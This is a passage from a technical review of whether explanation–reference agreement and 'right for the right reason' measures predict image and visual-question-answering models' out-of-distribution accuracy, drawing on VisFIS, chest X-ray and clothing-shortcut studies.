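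Viviano and colleagues caution that they studied only medical tasks with small samples and very large shifts, and that stronger claims would need other settings. They also acknowledge that none of these methods removes shortcuts inside the reference region. The study is good evidence against treating agreement as a reliable guide to generalisation, but it doesn't rule out a useful relationship elsewhere.

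### Predicting accuracy from right-reason measures

Ying and colleagues, who developed VisFIS, asked whether researchers who have only in-distribution data can better predict a model's out-of-distribution accuracy by measuring whether it uses the right evidence.

They used 100 visual question answering models of the same design, UpDn, trained on CLEVR-XAI with different objectives and random seeds. Three "right for the right reason" measures came from altering the input:

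- Sufficiency is the model's accuracy when it sees only the relevant objects.
- Invariance is how often its answer stays the same when some irrelevant objects are added to the relevant ones.
- Uncertainty is its average confidence when it sees only irrelevant objects, where lower is better.

They fitted a statistical model to 90 of the models, used it to predict the out-of-distribution accuracy of the other 10, and repeated this 10,000 times with different splits. They did the same with 45 models for each of three other combinations of data and design. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy for the held-out models.

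| Used for the prediction | CLEVR-XAI, UpDn | GQA, UpDn | VQA-HAT, UpDn | CLEVR-XAI, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.333 | 0.584 | 0.627 | 0.553 |
| Invariance | 0.157 | 0.526 | 0.148 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty | 0.021 | 0.459 | 0.530 | 0.024 |
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.850 | 0.898 |
| Accuracy and all three measures | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.859 |
| Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.883 |

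In-distribution accuracy was a much better predictor of generalisation than any right-reason measure. Adding the three measures to it made the predictions slightly worse in three cases and slightly better in one. Adding the plausibility and faithfulness of the explanations gave the same pattern. Sufficiency alone had correlations of up to 0.627, so the measures have some predictive value, but they add little useful information to accuracy.

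One reason for caution is that many of these models were trained on the same properties that the measures test. Hiding random objects during training raised sufficiency from 48.8% to 73.6% because the models learned to handle missing objects, but it raised out-of-distribution accuracy by only 2.3 points. Sufficiency might be a better guide to generalisation for models that were not trained on images with hidden objects.

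Plausibility was even more weakly correlated with accuracy. The correlation across the UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI was 0.14 ± 0.19, so it could easily be zero. In the next table, plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Training objective | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 28.8 |
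| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 8.6 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| VisFIS (all four) | 43.8 | 22.7 |

The most accurate version, VisFIS, had less plausible explanations than the model trained on labels alone.

### When a plausible explanation goes with a right answer

The results differ when predictions are analysed individually. Ying and colleagues divided 4 million predictions on CLEVR-XAI into three groups by the faithfulness of their explanations. They tested faithfulness by measuring how much the model's confidence changed when they kept only the highest-ranked objects or removed them.

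In the most faithful group, predictions with the most plausible explanations were right about 90% of the time, and those with the least plausible ones about 12.5% of the time. In the least faithful group, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy. The pattern was similar on the other datasets and with LXMERT, though sometimes weaker.

If a model is asked for the colour of a cube and a faithful explanation points to a sphere, the model has probably used the wrong object. An unfaithful explanation that points to the sphere doesn't reveal which object the model used. But a link between good explanations and right answers need not be causal, as Ying and colleagues point out. Easy questions could produce both.

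A relationship that is strong across a model's individual predictions can disappear when models are compared. Suppose all of model A's explanations are faithful and half of them point to the right object. With the percentages above, its accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 12.5%, or about 51%. Suppose model B's explanations are all unfaithful and only a fifth of them point to the right object, but it answers 60% of the questions correctly. Model B is then more accurate than model A despite having worse explanations.

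In the experiment, only 22% of the least plausible explanations from models with low average plausibility were in the most faithful group, and the answers were often right anyway. For models with medium average plausibility, the figure was 85%, and those answers were often wrong. Comparing two models' average plausibility is therefore misleading if their explanations differ in faithfulness.

### Heatmaps as a warning at a new hospital

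Even if agreement can't rank models, it might show which of a model's diagnoses to distrust. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They used two unguided networks trained on NIH chest X-rays, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Each network made 303,768 decisions on other NIH images and on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

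Their agreement score divides the share of the attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, the score is 1.5. They then measured how well this score separated correct positive findings from false alarms, compared with the network's own confidence. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing. The results for DenseNet-121 were:

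| Hospital | Attribution in the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For the transformer, the agreement score stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 everywhere. Chapagai and colleagues also combined confidence with agreement in an error detector calibrated on NIH data. Adding agreement helped negligibly at best, and for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi it lowered the detector's score by 0.023. In the NIH data, explanations concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with errors than with correct findings. The reverse was true in Hanoi, so the detector wrongly treated them as a sign of error there.

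In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the best explanation agreement reduced it to 50.3%.

Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of diseases. Within single diseases, agreement was close to useless at both the NIH and Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues suggest this is because a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence in the chest. Their reference region is the whole chest, so agreement can expose a network that relies on a corner token but not one that mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour. They didn't test whether agreement with a radiologist's outline of the disease would work better.

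### Later studies of guided models

More recent studies of guidance mostly find the same separation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* is the most controlled of these. Dembinsky and colleagues pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. They applied the four VisFIS objectives separately and measured how well the explanations agreed with the outline of the clothing.

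The invariance and alignment penalties improved agreement most, by up to 14 points on average, but had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy. The sufficiency objective, which trains the model on the clothing without its background, improved accuracy most but agreement only modestly. The researchers chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on images where the shortcut was random, so the accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated.

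They also tested the networks on pictures that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. When the shortcut was a square or a strongly linked background, networks trained with sufficiency usually got better on the clothing-only pictures and worse on the shortcut-only ones. The gain in accuracy therefore came with a change in what the networks used, even though the heatmaps changed less than with the explanation penalties.

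A study of brain scans found a similar result on familiar data. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to recognise three kinds of tumour. Their penalty requires the heatmap to move with the image, so that flipping the scan also flips the heatmap, and it uses no reference. The share of the attribution inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.9%, a gain smaller than the spread between different groups of patients. Results improved on one test of faithfulness, got worse on another and did not change on a third. The study used only one random seed and no data from another source, so it provides little evidence about generalisation.

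*Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) reaches a more positive conclusion. The study guided networks with maps of where people looked or what they marked on faces, irises and chest X-rays. The guided networks generalised better, and their heatmaps on test images were closer to the human maps and more stable between runs. But comparing guided with unguided networks can't establish whether the better heatmaps caused the gain, or whether the guided network with the best heatmaps was also the most accurate. *CAMAL* (2026), which trains attention to match outlines of objects, reports consistent improvements in agreement and faithfulness but only modest, task-dependent gains in performance.

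### Why agreement and accuracy come apart

Some shortcuts are spread across the image. In the pneumonia task, changing the view alters the size, position and brightness of almost everything in the picture, so a network can recognise the view from the lungs alone and its heatmap will look perfect. The tinted clothing tests this more directly, because the tint covers both the object and the background. Sufficiency helped less there than with squares or backgrounds, as one would expect if hiding the background leaves the shortcut in place. A shortcut confined to one spot, such as a chest drain, can have the same effect if it lies inside the reference region.

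Reference regions may also leave out useful evidence. Doctors usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a network that uses only the heart lacks part of the information. The circle in the study by Viviano and colleagues includes so much that a network could have high agreement while relying on the wrong organ. Neither problem explains the results on CLEVR-XAI, where the references are exact.

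Unfaithful attributions have the best direct support, because Ying and colleagues found a strong relationship among faithful explanations. Penalties can make this problem worse by improving the guided method's attributions more than they change the model. In the clothing experiment, agreement improved most under gradient-based methods, like the one used in training, and less under LIME, SHAP and occlusion. However, faithful explanations alone don't make a model accurate, since a faithful heatmap of a network that relies on the corner square highlights that square.

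Too little variation in agreement between models can hide a real relationship. Suppose that raising agreement by 0.1 raises AUC by 0.01, and that other factors make AUC vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. If agreement has a standard deviation of 0.15 across models, the expected correlation is 0.45. If the standard deviation is only 0.02, the expected correlation is 0.07, and detecting it would take well over a thousand models. This could matter for pneumonia, where average agreement ranged only from 0.02 to 0.08. It is a weaker explanation for the heart task, where agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, or for VisFIS, where plausibility varied widely and there were 100 models.

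The relationship can also have a threshold. In the earlier model with one coefficient for the lungs and one for the hospital mark, the diagnosis follows the larger coefficient when the mark reverses:

| Share of the attribution on the lungs | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy after the mark reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100% | 0% |
| 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% |

Raising agreement from 45% to 55% fixes the model completely, but further increases, up to 95%, have no effect. If the models in a study are all above the threshold between 45% and 55%, or all below it, agreement and accuracy will be unrelated.

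Finally, models can do well on many tests without using the relevant evidence. On the large GQA test that Reich and Schultz examined, UpDn and LXMERT relied on the relevant objects about equally often (for 23.5% and 23.7% of the questions), but LXMERT was more accurate (53.5% against 44.6%). On VQA-CPv2, LXMERT relied on them less often than UpDn did (17.4% against 23.5%) and was still slightly more accurate.

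The relationship was much stronger on Reich and Schultz's stricter test, which changes the relevant object. Four models with ordinary training relied on the relevant objects for 19–27% of the questions and answered 14–21% correctly. After training on accurate descriptions of those objects, the figures rose to 57–66% and 59–64% respectively. A fifth model, which follows explicit rules, relied on the relevant objects for 79% of the questions and answered 81% correctly. The relationship is strong partly because Reich and Schultz designed the test so that a model could hardly succeed without relying on the relevant objects. Their measure also checks whether answers depend on those objects, which is stricter than checking whether a heatmap matches a reference.
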